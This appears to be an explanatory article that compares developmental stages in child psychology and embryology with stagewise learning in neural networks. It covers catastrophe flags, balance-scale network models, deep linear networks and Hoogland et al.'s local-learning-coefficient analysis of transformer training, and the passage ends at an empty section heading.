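# Developmental stages in psychology and biology as a model for neural network training

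## What is a developmental stage in psychology and biology?

A developmental stage is a period of development that differs in kind, not just in degree, from the periods before and after it. Psychologists apply the idea to children, and embryologists to embryos. Some machine-learning researchers now apply it to neural network training. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, for example, reported stages in transformers in 2024. A neural network turns inputs into predictions using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The loss landscape is the loss as a surface over all possible parameter settings. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point in training. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes information between positions in a text.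 In-context learning is a model's ability to predict better by using examples or patterns in its input, without changing its parameters.

### Piaget's stages

The best-known stage theory comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980), who noticed while working at a Paris school in 1919 that children of different ages made different kinds of mistakes. He divided cognitive development into four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants learn about the world by acting on it, and they come to understand that objects still exist when out of sight. In the preoperational stage, up to about seven, children use words, images and pretend play but cannot yet work through a logical step in their heads. In the concrete operational stage, up to eleven or twelve, they reason logically about things they can see or handle. In the formal operational stage, they can also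 reason about abstractions and hypotheses.

Piaget made three claims about stages beyond the ages at which they occur. First, children pass through the stages in the same order, though some do so faster than others. Second, thinking differs in quality from one stage to the next, so a five-year-old reasons differently from a ten-year-old, not just less accurately. Third, a single structure of mental operations underlies each stage and governs performance on many tasks. This last claim can be tested, because it implies that a child should become able to solve tasks with the same logic at about the same time.

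Children often solve some problems years before others that, in Piaget's theory, require the same mental operations. One example is conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when its shape changes. If an adult rolls one of two equal balls of clay into a sausage, a typical seven-year-old knows that both still contain the same amount of clay but denies that they weigh the same. Children usually master conservation of amount at six or seven, weight at nine or ten, and volume at eleven or twelve. They can also put sticks in order of length about three years before they can put blocks in order of weight. Piaget knew of these lags and called them horizontal décalage, but naming them does not explain them. If a child has the operations that solve both tasks, something else must determine when the child can use them, and knowing the child's stage is then rather little help in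 predicting which problems the child will solve.

The neo-Piagetians replied by basing stages on something other than logic. Juan Pascual-Leone proposed that the number of mental units a child can hold in mind rises from one at age two or three to seven at fifteen, growing by one every second year. Two tasks with the same logic may need different numbers of units, which would explain the lag. Robbie Case argued for separate conceptual structures for domains such as number, space and social behaviour, each of them broad but none covering the whole mind. Kurt Fischer treated unevenness as normal and measured children's levels by their best performance with familiar material and help. These theories keep the fixed order of stages but give up much of the rest of the concept, since a child may be at different levels in different domains, and a capacity that grows by one unit every second year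 looks more like a change in quantity than a change in kind.

### How to test for a discontinuity

A process can be divided into phases and still be continuous. In 1969 John Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill wrote Piaget's account of conservation as an equation, P = Pₐ × P_b^(1−k). P is the chance of solving a task, Pₐ is the chance that the child has the relevant operation working, P_b is a coefficient for the task's difficulty, and k rises from 0 to 1 as difficulty stops mattering. The equation covers four phases, from failure to full mastery, without any jumps. In *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, van der Maas and Molenaar (1995) make this point against a family of models in which improvement can speed up but never jumps.

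Their own definition of a discontinuity comes from catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies the ways in which a system's resting states can change abruptly while its conditions change smoothly. They used the form called the cusp:

V = X⁴/4 − aX²/2 − bX

X is the behaviour, in this case a child's conservation score, while a and b are the conditions, or control variables. The system settles where V is at a minimum, like a ball in a valley. Setting the slope of V to zero gives the resting states:

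X³ − aX − b = 0

When a is negative, this equation has one solution for every b, and X changes smoothly with b. When a is positive, it has three solutions for any b between −(2a/3)√(a/3) and +(2a/3)√(a/3). The outer two are valleys and the middle one is an unstable ridge.

Suppose a = 3, so that this range runs from −2 to 2, and let b rise slowly from −3. At first there is a single valley, at a negative X. A second valley opens when b passes −2, but the ball stays in the first. At b = 2 the first valley, by now at X = −1, disappears, and the ball falls into the remaining one at X = 2, even though a has stayed fixed and b has risen smoothly. If b then decreases, the ball stays in the valley at positive X until b reaches −2, where X drops from 1 to −2.

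In van der Maas and Molenaar's model of conservation, the control variables are the child's cognitive capacity and the influence of misleading appearances, such as the height of the water in a narrow glass. These variables correspond to a and b after the axes are rotated. Van der Maas and Molenaar define the transition as the whole period in which both valleys exist, so the jump is only one event within it. Robert Gilmore derived eight observable signs of such a period, called catastrophe flags, in 1981.

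| Flag | What an observer would see | Would fast continuous growth produce it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Scores leap from one measurement to the next | Yes |
| Bimodality | Scores across children form two peaks | Yes |
| Inaccessibility | Hardly anyone stays at the scores in between | No, but tests usually merge it with bimodality |
| Hysteresis | The switch up and the switch back happen at different values of a control variable | No |
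| Divergence | Children with almost the same starting point end far apart | No |
| Anomalous variance | Answers and strategies fluctuate strongly | Growth models do not predict it |
| Divergence of linear response | A small disturbance sets off large swings | Apparently not |
| Critical slowing down | Behaviour takes longer to settle after a disturbance | Apparently not |

The two flags that are easiest to look for, the jump and the two peaks, are therefore the weakest evidence. Van der Maas and Molenaar call them necessary but not sufficient, and advise researchers to find as many flags as possible at once. Hysteresis is much harder to explain away, but researchers can look for it only after they identify a control variable and find a way to raise and lower it. Anomalous variance is stronger evidence than the jump or the two peaks, but weaker than hysteresis because a child who gets half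 the items right has more room to vary than one who gets all or none, however the child is learning.

### The 1995 conservation study

Van der Maas and Molenaar applied the model to a computer version of Piaget's water-pouring test. The screen shows one of two glasses being emptied into a glass of another shape, and the child presses a key to say which side has more or whether they are equal. In a first trial with 94 children, this test and the traditional interview gave the same result for 79. The main study followed 101 children at one school, aged between 6.2 and 10.6 years at the start, through 11 sessions over seven months. Six scored items per session were used to identify which rule a child was using. This method is adapted from one by Robert Siegler, who also used his on the balance-scale task.

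Of the 101 children, 42 judged by height and never used the correct rule, 20 used the correct rule and never judged by height, and 8 mostly guessed or followed irrelevant rules. The remaining 31 used both rules at some point, and the researchers classed them as transitional. Scores rose sharply in 24 of these 31. The researchers aligned the 24 records in time so that the rises coincided, then fitted a regression with two terms, a straight line over sessions and a step at the rise. The regression explained 88% of the variance, and only the step was significant (t = 20.25, against 1.57 for the line).

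This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The 24 children were selected because their scores rose sharply, and their records were aligned on that rise, so a step at that point was almost certain to fit. The change did take place between two sessions, within about three weeks, but Van der Maas and Molenaar concede that very fast continuous growth would look the same at that spacing. Evidence that is difficult to reconcile with gradual growth comes from a single child, who switched during a pause of about 30 seconds within one session.

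Evidence for the stronger flags was mixed. Transitional children contradicted themselves on repeated items, but guessers did so more. Transitional children also didn't differ notably in how often they alternated between answers. They did make disproportionate use of one odd strategy, answering "equal" to every item, including those where the amounts differed. They produced 15 of the 27 instances but only about 29% of the response patterns, and seven of them did it just before they began to answer correctly. The strategy looks like a discovery applied too widely, and the authors were unsure whether it counts as anomalous variance.

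To test for hysteresis, the researchers rolled a ball of clay into sausages of 10, 20, 40 and 80 cm and then back again, asking 65 children at each length whether it weighed the same as a standard ball. Forty-three children answered correctly throughout. The researchers classified eight response patterns as hysteresis, but in five of them the child switched back earlier than the cusp model allows, and in another both switches came at the same length. Only two show the delay that the model predicts. A version with liquid, given to 80 children, produced four hysteresis patterns. The researchers call the clay results inconclusive.

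The study provides fair evidence of abrupt change on one task, in about a quarter of the children it followed. It cannot settle Piaget's claim that a single structure changes across many tasks, because it tested only water-pouring.

### Numbered stages in the embryo

Catastrophe theory drew partly on ideas about how embryos develop. In 1957 the British biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a tilted landscape of branching valleys. Each valley leads to a type of cell, the ridges keep the cell on its course, and genes act like pegs beneath the surface that set its height. The French mathematician René Thom described such landscapes mathematically in *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis* (1972). He treated a cell's state as a minimum of a potential whose control variables are time and the cell's position in the embryo. At a singularity, where the slope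 and curvature of the potential are both zero, a minimum can vanish. Neighbouring cells then settle into different states, and a boundary between tissues appears. Smooth changes in the causes can therefore produce an abrupt change in form. Thom's argument was qualitative and gave no way to tell whether a particular stage of an animal's development ends at a singularity.

The numbered stages in embryology textbooks have a more practical origin. In 1828 Karl Ernst von Baer divided the development of the chick into 21 days, but he found it "a real nuisance" that embryos of the same age differed. In the 1890s the German anatomist Franz Keibel compared the organs of pig embryos and found their timing so jumbled that he could not identify the "fish stage" that evolutionary theories of the day required. This resembles décalage, since parts expected to develop together did not. Hopwood (2007), in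 *A history of normal plates, tables and stages in vertebrate embryology*, recounts that Keibel and his closest collaborators then published series of individual embryos and avoided the word "stage" altogether.

Later embryologists brought the word "stage" back because experimenters who grafted tissue between embryos had to operate at comparable points in development, and laboratories had to understand one another's reports. Ross Harrison sent drawings of his salamander stages to nearly 90 laboratories but never formally published the full series himself. He wrote in 1918 that he had designated the stages "arbitrarily", and later likened them to a few frames from a film. Viktor Hamburger and Howard Hamilton looked for outward features of the chick embryo that a researcher could recognise quickly, such as the limb buds. When George Streeter sorted the Carnegie Institution's human embryos in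 1942, he at first preferred the geologist's word "horizon" because he thought "stage" implied too much precision.

Streeter's scheme became the 23 Carnegie stages, which cover the first eight weeks of human development. O'Rahilly and Muller (1987), in *Developmental Stages in Human Embryos*, assign an embryo to a stage by its form rather than its age or length. They quote the embryologist Gavin de Beer's description of a stage as "merely an arbitrarily cut section through the time-axis" of an organism's life. Streeter set the end of the embryonic period at the first bone marrow in the upper arm, and he said that this choice, too, was arbitrary.

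Embryologists have good reason to stage embryos by form rather than age. Toulany, Morales-Navarrete and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering developmental time and tempo using deep learning*, found that zebrafish and medaka embryos develop about twice as fast in water that is 10 °C warmer, so age alone is a poor measure of how far an embryo has developed. For embryologists, then, a stage is a convention for comparing specimens. The convention relies on a real order, since Streeter eventually concluded that human organs develop on a definite schedule relative to one another, and staging tables would not work without one. But development can follow a reliable order without a break between one numbered stage and the next.

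Researchers can look for breaks between stages by measuring gene activity. Bozinovic, Sit and colleagues (2011), in *Gene expression throughout a vertebrate's embryogenesis*, measured the activity of 6,857 genes at all 40 stages of a small fish, *Fundulus heteroclitus*. The number of genes whose activity changed from one stage to the next ranged from 5 to 665, and about 70 would be expected by chance. Fifteen of the 39 boundaries fell below that level. Several of these were in gastrulation, a textbook landmark in which the embryo forms its basic tissue layers. The largest change came at hatching.

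The 40 stages also fell into three broad clusters, but hatching lies inside the third, and the boundary between the first and second is not among the five with the most changes. Two reasonable ways of dividing the same data therefore put the boundaries in different places. The samples also came from stages that the researchers had already defined, so they cannot show how sharply anything changed between those stages.

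Finer sampling also shows continuity with some uneven spots. Toulany and colleagues describe transitions between embryonic stages as usually smooth, but report that their image-comparing network can automatically identify the main epochs of development. *Continuous transcriptome analysis reveals novel patterns of early gene expression in Drosophila* (2023) places 84 fruit-fly embryos on one unbroken path, with wider gaps where the embryo's own genes switch on in two waves. The type of map used does not preserve distances well, so the width of the gaps is only suggestive.

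### Continuous and discrete change in single cells

Waddington's picture was about cells, and researchers can now measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many thousands of cells. They have often studied blood formation. In *Cell Fate Decision as High-Dimensional Critical State Transition*, Mojtahedi, Skupin and colleagues (2016) treated blood progenitor cells with signals that push them towards one fate or another. They describe a stage on the third day when the distribution of a surface protein's level across the population has two peaks. As with the children, this bimodality could have more than one explanation.

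Freedman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A dynamical systems treatment of transcriptomic trajectories in hematopoiesis*, looked for something closer to anomalous variance. A cell in a valley returns to the bottom after a random disturbance. As the valley flattens, the pull back weakens and the same disturbances carry cells further. The variance in the direction of the weakest pull is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of that pull, so it should rise sharply as λ approaches zero. λ reaches zero at a bifurcation, where the set of resting states changes, as when a valley vanishes in the cusp. The test uses only the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the cells differ most, so it needs no model of how the genes interact.

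Freedman and colleagues used data from mouse blood stem cells growing in culture. They took 61,310 cells that were becoming neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and ordered them by how far their gene activity had moved from that of the earliest cells. They then computed the variance in 121 overlapping groups of cells along this order. It stayed nearly flat for most of the path and spiked at group 109, far above the level in shuffled data. The spike matches a known step in maturation, from promyelocyte to myelocyte, and the cells there form two populations. An earlier rise, from group 85, matches the point at which cells commit to the neutrophil line, but it barely differs from the shuffled data.

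The spike is the better evidence of the two, though it depends on how the cells were ordered. Sequencing destroys a cell, so nobody watched any single cell change, and a group that happened to mix two cell types would also show high variance and two peaks. A second ordering method gave the same rise and spike, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

The variance showed no signal at some other recognised changes of cell type. These include the step from common myeloid progenitor to granulocyte-monocyte progenitor, which biologists draw as a separate branch point in the family tree of blood cells. Freedman and colleagues suggest that cells may not be committed at that step and may need a continuing signal to continue along that path, or that much earlier biases have already steered them.

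## Did earlier neural networks develop in stages?

By the late 1980s, psychologists were looking for stages in neural networks, which then had a few dozen units and served as models of how children learn. Training changes such a network in very small steps, which made it a good way to test whether gradual learning can produce stages. Researchers disagreed about the results for two decades, partly because they meant different things by "stage".

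### The balance-scale task

Most of the argument concerned a task that Piaget devised with his colleague Bärbel Inhelder. A child sees a beam with pegs along both sides of a pivot. Each side has some weights on one of its pegs, and a pin stops the beam from moving. The child says which side would go down without the pin, or whether the two sides would balance. In 1976 Siegler proposed that children answer with one of four rules:

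- **Rule I:** compare only the number of weights.
- **Rule II:** compare the weights, and look at distance only if the weights are equal.
- **Rule III:** always look at both, but guess or muddle through when they point to different sides.
- **Rule IV:** multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results.

Suppose the left side has three weights on the second peg and the right side has two on the fourth. Weight times distance is 6 on the left and 8 on the right, so the right side goes down, but a child using Rule I or Rule II says the left side will. The two rules give different answers only on "distance items", which have equal weights at unequal distances. A child using Rule I says these balance.

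In *Parallel distributed processing* (1989), the psychologist James McClelland trained a network on this task and reported "relatively abrupt transitions corresponding to stage shifts" in children. By a stage he meant a period in which the network's answers fit one of Siegler's rules. *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) describes the network as having 20 input units for the possible weights and distances, four hidden units and two output units, one for each side. An activation above 2/3 in the left output unit counted as "left goes down", one below 1/3 as "right goes down", and anything between as "balance". A gradual rise in that unit's activation from 0.66 to 0.67 therefore changes the answer abruptly from "balance" to "left goes down".

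The order of the rules also depended partly on the training set. It contained all 625 combinations of one to five weights at one to five distances on each side, plus nine extra copies of every item with equal distances. Distance was therefore irrelevant in 1,250 of the 1,750 items, and the network learned to use weight first. Schapiro and McClelland say it is unclear whether children attend to weight first for the same reason. Distance may be harder to judge, because it depends on the positions of both the pivot and the weights.

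### Catastrophe flags in networks and children

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated McClelland's simulations with the stricter definition from catastrophe theory. They looked for catastrophe flags and found no evidence of stage transitions. In a second simulation, their network behaved as if it had learned links between stimuli and responses, not rules. Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, used a different method, fitting models that sort people into a few groups by their pattern of answers. They found rules in the answers of 484 schoolchildren, though not always Siegler's, but the models did not fit the answers of McClelland's network.

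Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, reported that children did show four of the five flags tested: two peaks in the scores, few scores in between, sudden jumps and hysteresis. They did not find the fifth, divergence. They gave the task to 314 children in one experiment and 302 in another, all aged six to ten. To test for hysteresis, they used nine distance items in a row, in which the difference between the two distances grew and then shrank. A child showing hysteresis would switch to correct answers as the difference grew, and switch back to wrong answers only at a smaller difference.

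Only seven of the 314 children in the first experiment did this, and three of them switched back only one step later than they would have without hysteresis. Another 26 switched to correct answers and never switched back, which counts as a sudden jump. But nine children also made such a jump in a control test, in which only the shade of the weights changed. The two peaks, the weaker kind of evidence, are much clearer in these data than the hysteresis.

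Schapiro and McClelland then gave the original network the same test. Its scores had two peaks, like the children's, but it showed no jumps and no hysteresis. It could hardly have shown either, because the researchers froze its connections during testing, as in earlier simulations. A frozen network gives the same answer to an item regardless of which items came before it. The missing hysteresis is therefore weak evidence about whether the network had changed abruptly during training.

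They added a little random noise to the network and an adjustable level of attention to weight and to distance. After each item, this level changed to make the network's last answer more definite. The connections still stayed fixed during the test.

| Pattern in the hysteresis test | Children (314) | Original network (560 tests) | Extended network (1,680 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis: switches back at a smaller difference than it switched up | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
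| Sudden jump: switches up and stays there | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Maxwell pattern: switches both ways at the same difference | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The extended network showed the same four flags as the children. The Maxwell pattern, which is not a flag, is what one would expect from a child who notices large differences in distance but misses small ones. Schapiro and McClelland conclude that the flags do not prove a discontinuity, since a network that changes gradually can produce them.

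Schapiro and McClelland argue strongly against treating the flags as proof, but their account of the children is weaker. Among children who began with the typical Rule I score and improved by the end of the session, about 43% skipped the scores between Rule I and Rule II, compared with about 11% in the network. Eleven children also made sudden jumps only when the difference in distance reached four or five pegs, which was later than any jump the network made. Schapiro and McClelland accept that a few children may change abruptly. Their extended network is also not gradual in every respect, because it adjusts attention towards one of three distinct answers. A defender of the cusp model could reply that this feedback is the sort of mechanism that holds a system in one state or another.

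Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004), in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*, looked for a network with a true bifurcation. They knew of no network model of a developmental transition that had one, and thought one would be extremely difficult to build because a bifurcation makes a system unstable. They tried an adaptive resonance network, which sorts inputs into categories and whose category units excite and inhibit one another. As they widened the range of the inhibition, the number of units active at once fell from twelve to one and then to none, with bifurcations along the way. Each category has its own unit when only one is active, but when six or seven are active, categories share units. In one simulation, the two most similar inputs shared five of seven units.

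Here a difference in degree produces a difference in kind, as a stage theory requires. However, Raijmakers and Molenaar set the range of inhibition themselves and kept it fixed while the network learned. They had shown that networks on either side of a bifurcation learn differently, but had not yet shown a network crossing one as it develops.

### How smooth learning can look staged

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) later trained networks to list the features of living things in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. A network learned to tell animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and individual items last. To explain this order, they derived the course of learning in a deep linear network, which has several layers but only adds and multiplies, so it is simple enough to solve with pen and paper. Adding a second layer to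 a one-layer linear network changes how it learns, although it doesn't let the network compute anything new.

The relation between items and features can be split into independent parts called modes. Each mode links a contrast among the items, such as animals against plants, to the features that go with it. Its strength, s, is how much of the relation it accounts for, and in data with a hierarchy the broad contrasts are the strong ones. If the network starts with a small amount a₀ of a mode, the amount it has learned by time t is:

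a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here τ sets the time scale and depends on the learning rate. This curve is the solution of a simpler equation, τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a). The factor a appears because the change in each layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so a mode that has barely begun to grow grows slowly. The factor s − a slows growth again as the mode nears full strength. The result is an S-shaped curve, which reaches half its final height at:

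t½ = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1)

Take τ = 1 and two modes, a strong one with s = 3 and a weak one with s = 1.

| Starting size a₀ | Strong mode half learned at | Weak mode half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.33 | 3.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

From the smaller start, the strong mode is 90% learned at time 1.70, but the weak one does not reach 10% until 2.35. If the loss is half the squared error, these two modes contribute 5.0 to it at first and about 0.5 at time 1.70. That falls only to about 0.4 by time 2.35, then drops towards zero, so the loss falls in two stages with a plateau between them. From the larger start there is no plateau, because the weak mode is half learned while the strong one is still growing.

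A smaller start lengthens the wait before each mode rises quickly, especially for the weak mode, but does not make either step steeper. Whatever a₀ is, a mode takes (τ/s)·ln 9 to go from 10% to 90%, or 0.73 for the strong mode and 2.20 for the weak one. The larger start is a rougher illustration because the formula assumes that the weights of the two layers are balanced and already line up with the modes, which is a fair approximation only when the weights start small.

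There is no discontinuity here by the catastrophe-theory definition, because each mode has a single minimum, at a = s, which is present from the start. Learning is delayed because training begins close to a = 0, which is also a resting state, though an unstable one. The same network on the same data can therefore appear to learn in stages or all at once, depending on its initial weights.

### Which examples matter at which time

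Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used this model to study influence, meaning how much the loss on one training example changes if another example counts for more. They cite Piaget and McClelland among those who found that learners grasp broad categories before fine ones. They trained their network to learn 15 features of eight living things, starting from very small weights, which is when the model's learning appears most clearly staged.

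The influence of one example on another changed sign during training. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made the sparrow harder to learn. Influence peaked as each distinction formed. Lee and colleagues found much the same curves by sampling parameter settings near each checkpoint, by calculating from the growth formula, and by retraining the network without the dog. They chose the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results, so that match is weaker support than the calculation.

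They also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, at different points in training. This affected learning about the cat most when the measured influence was at its extremes. Removing the dog harmed that learning most around pass 3,000 and helped it most around pass 6,000, because by then the network had to tell the two animals apart. The sparrow's most sensitive period came earlier. This experiment is good evidence that the timing of an example matters, at least in a network this small.

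It is weaker evidence for the theory behind the study. Lee and colleagues had predicted the peaks by imagining a probability distribution over parameter settings that is split between two solutions, with a share p around one and 1 − p around the other. The split adds this term to the covariance between the losses on examples i and j:

p(1 − p)·Δᵢ·Δⱼ

Δ is the difference between an example's expected losses under the two solutions. The term is largest when p is one half, so influence should peak in the middle of a transition. But the growth formula also produces peaks and changes of sign, without any split between solutions. A peak in influence is therefore compatible with smooth change, as is a sudden jump in a child's scores.

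Lee and colleagues found similar patterns in a 14-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of public language models. At first, learning about opening brackets helped the model learn about closing brackets and vice versa, but later each hindered the other. They also trained their own copy of the model, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, and tested it on random text that repeats itself halfway through. A model can predict the repetition only with an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Influence among the repeated words rose sharply just after these heads began to form. Giving repeated patterns more weight in training at that point sped up the heads' formation much more than doing so earlier.

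### Phase transitions as the unit of development

This work belongs to developmental interpretability, a research programme that began in 2023 and examines how a network's internal structure forms during training in order to understand that structure. Its founders drew a parallel with developmental biology because biologists also try to understand a complex system that assembles itself, the adult animal, through the main steps of its growth from an embryo. They acknowledged the influence of Thom, whose work on form also underlies the catastrophe flags. Among other things, they hoped to detect when a model acquires a dangerous capability, so that developers could intervene or stop training.

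The founders chose as their unit of study the phase transition, a term from physics for a change such as water freezing. They gave three reasons. Researchers had already reported sudden changes in training, including the formation of induction circuits. Such changes should be easy to find, because measurable quantities shift sharply around them. And they might be the same from one network to another, much as individual mice differ but have the same organs in the same arrangement. The founders' working hypothesis was that enough of what a network learns, though not all of it, emerges this way for phase transitions to organise the study of the rest.

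One critic objected that an S-shaped loss curve is not a phase transition in the physicist's sense, which requires a change in the minimum of some form of energy. The critic argued that induction circuits probably produce such curves because they have several parts, each of little use until the others are in place. The two layers of a deep linear network depend on each other in the same way, and the network produces S-shaped curves without a change in the minimum.

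In reply, the founders distinguished two kinds of transition. In a dynamical transition, a training run moves from near one resting point of the loss to near another. In a Bayesian transition, the kind that singular learning theory describes, the most probable region of parameter settings changes as the amount of data grows. They conjectured that a Bayesian transition underlies most of the sudden changes seen in training, since both kinds depend on the shape of the loss landscape. They had checked this in a toy model in 2023, but said that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in larger networks. They had also conceded from the start that phase transitions during training have "an unclear scientific status". Physicists define a phase transition for a system of very many particles, and a single training run is more like the path of one particle.

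## How did Hoogland et al. find stages in transformer training?

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages in transformers without first proving that phase transitions occur in them. They estimated the degeneracy of the loss landscape at many checkpoints. Degeneracy is the extent to which parameters can vary near a point without changing the loss. They put a boundary wherever the estimate briefly stopped changing, then examined what the network had learned between boundaries. Their measure of degeneracy comes from singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models with degenerate loss landscapes, including neural networks.

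### The local learning coefficient

Suppose the loss has a local minimum at some parameter setting. Let V(ε) be the volume of all nearby settings whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. As ε approaches zero, the volume shrinks like this:

V(ε) ~ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, and m is a whole number that affects only the slowly changing logarithm. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The following examples have two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and m is 1, so the logarithm drops out.

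| Loss near the minimum | Settings with loss at most ε | LLC | If ε becomes 16 times smaller, the area becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of radius √ε | 1 | 16 times smaller |
| w₁² | A strip of width 2√ε | 1/2 | 4 times smaller |
| w₁⁴ | A strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 2 times smaller |

A higher LLC means less degeneracy and a more complex model. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, each parameter adds 1/2, so a model with d parameters has an LLC of d/2. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) interprets the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with half the error. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that settings slightly worse than the best one matter because, with finite training data, a learner will probably end up with one of them.

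The LLC does not measure steepness. Changing the first loss in the table to 100w₁² + w₂² makes the area ten times smaller at every ε, but the area still shrinks in proportion to ε, so the LLC is still 1.

Nobody can calculate such volumes directly for a large network, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC by sampling. A program starts at a checkpoint and takes many small steps through parameter space. Each step combines a push down the slope of the loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint and a random nudge. To estimate the LLC, the program subtracts the checkpoint's loss from the average loss along this walk and multiplies the difference by nβ, a number that sets how much the loss counts against the random nudges.

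In a direction where the loss rises quadratically, the walk adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss. How steeply it rises doesn't change this amount, because a steeper rise also keeps the walk closer to the checkpoint. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, which matches the definition. By the same reasoning, a direction where the loss rises as the fourth power gives 1/4, and a flat one gives 0. These values leave out the pull back towards the checkpoint. That pull hides directions where the loss rises only slightly.

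The estimates are therefore a better guide to how the LLC changes during training than to its exact value. For the larger of the two models, they lie between 100 and 200, whereas a landscape with no degeneracy would give about 1.7 million. Some of that gap probably comes from the sampling settings. Training this model took about 6 hours on one graphics processor, but estimating its LLC at all the checkpoints took about 200 hours.

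### Why SLT predicts sudden changes

Bayesian learning gives every parameter setting a probability and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. The free energy F of a region of settings is the negative logarithm of the region's total weight, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Watanabe proved that, for a large number of examples n, the free energy is approximately:

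F = nL + λ log n

L is the loss at the region's best point and λ is the LLC there. A region can therefore have low free energy because it fits the data well or because it is simple.

Suppose a simple region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. With 1,000 examples, F is about 569 for the simple region and 628 for the complex one, so the simple one is far more probable. The two values of F are equal when 0.01n = 10 log n, which happens near n = 9,100. With 20,000 examples, F is about 10,099 for the simple region and 9,998 for the complex one. The odds change quickly, from about 100 to 1 in favour of the simple region at 8,600 examples to about 100 to 1 against it at 9,630. When the complex region becomes the more probable one, the loss goes down and the LLC goes up.

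The theorem is about Bayesian learning. Gradient training follows a single parameter setting as it moves through the landscape, and the number of training steps is not the same as the number of examples in Watanabe's formula. Hoogland and colleagues use the Bayesian process to motivate their method and say that relating it to gradient training requires further theory, so the prediction of sudden changes applies to their networks only by analogy.

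### How the researchers drew the boundaries

Hoogland et al. define a stage as the period between two neighbouring LLC plateaus, which are brief pauses in the curve of LLC estimates. To find the plateaus, they estimated the LLC at each checkpoint, using the same random nudges every time to reduce noise in the curve. They smoothed the curve with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical fit, and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They put a boundary wherever the slope was zero, as at a peak or trough. Where the curve flattens and then continues in the same direction, the slope may only come close to zero, so they set a threshold and put the boundary at the flattest point where the slope was below it.

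After finding the boundaries between stages, Hoogland et al. looked for matching changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure, using measures suited to each model. A researcher can therefore find the boundaries without already knowing what the network is learning, but still has to work out what each stage consists of.

### The language model

The first model was a small transformer with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. The researchers trained the model for 50,000 steps to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in about five billion tokens of text. The changes in loss and LLC below come from the paper's first version, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

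| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | To use position, and common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First part of the induction circuit |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Second part of the induction circuit |
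| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No change identified |

At around step 900, the model's predictions come closest to the frequencies of token pairs in the training text. Replacing the model's information about position with zeros barely changes the loss before that point, but noticeably increases it afterwards. The model then also starts to predict common longer sequences, which requires information about the order of the tokens.

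The researchers illustrate the induction circuit with the surname Dursley, which the model reads as the three tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". A head in the first layer gives each token a record of the one before it, so "urs" has a record of "D". When "D" appears again, a head in the second layer uses that record to attend to the earlier "urs" and makes "urs" a more likely prediction. In LM3, the first-layer heads begin to attend strongly to the previous token, and in LM4, the second-layer heads begin to find earlier matches. In-context learning, which the researchers measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, improves at the same time.

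The boundary at step 900 has the best support, since several separate measures change there. The boundaries around the induction circuit are less clear. Its first-layer heads keep developing through LM3 and LM4, and its second-layer heads begin to read the output of first-layer heads near the start of LM2, more than 5,000 steps before LM3. LM5 takes up about two-thirds of training, and the loss falls more during it than during LM3, but the researchers did not find out what the model was learning.

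Explaining the order of these developments does not require a special theory of stages either. A model that ignores position can hardly learn three-token sequences, and, as the critic of the phase-transition idea argued, the parts of an induction circuit depend on each other.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer version. It too learned token pairs and began to use position at step 900, but its LLC curve has an additional plateau around step 400, followed by a fall that the researchers did not investigate closely. The method therefore divided the two models' early training differently, even though their behaviour changed at the same time. The researchers also suspect that their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens made the plateau at step 900 more prominent, because a small vocabulary makes token pairs more frequent.

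### The regression model

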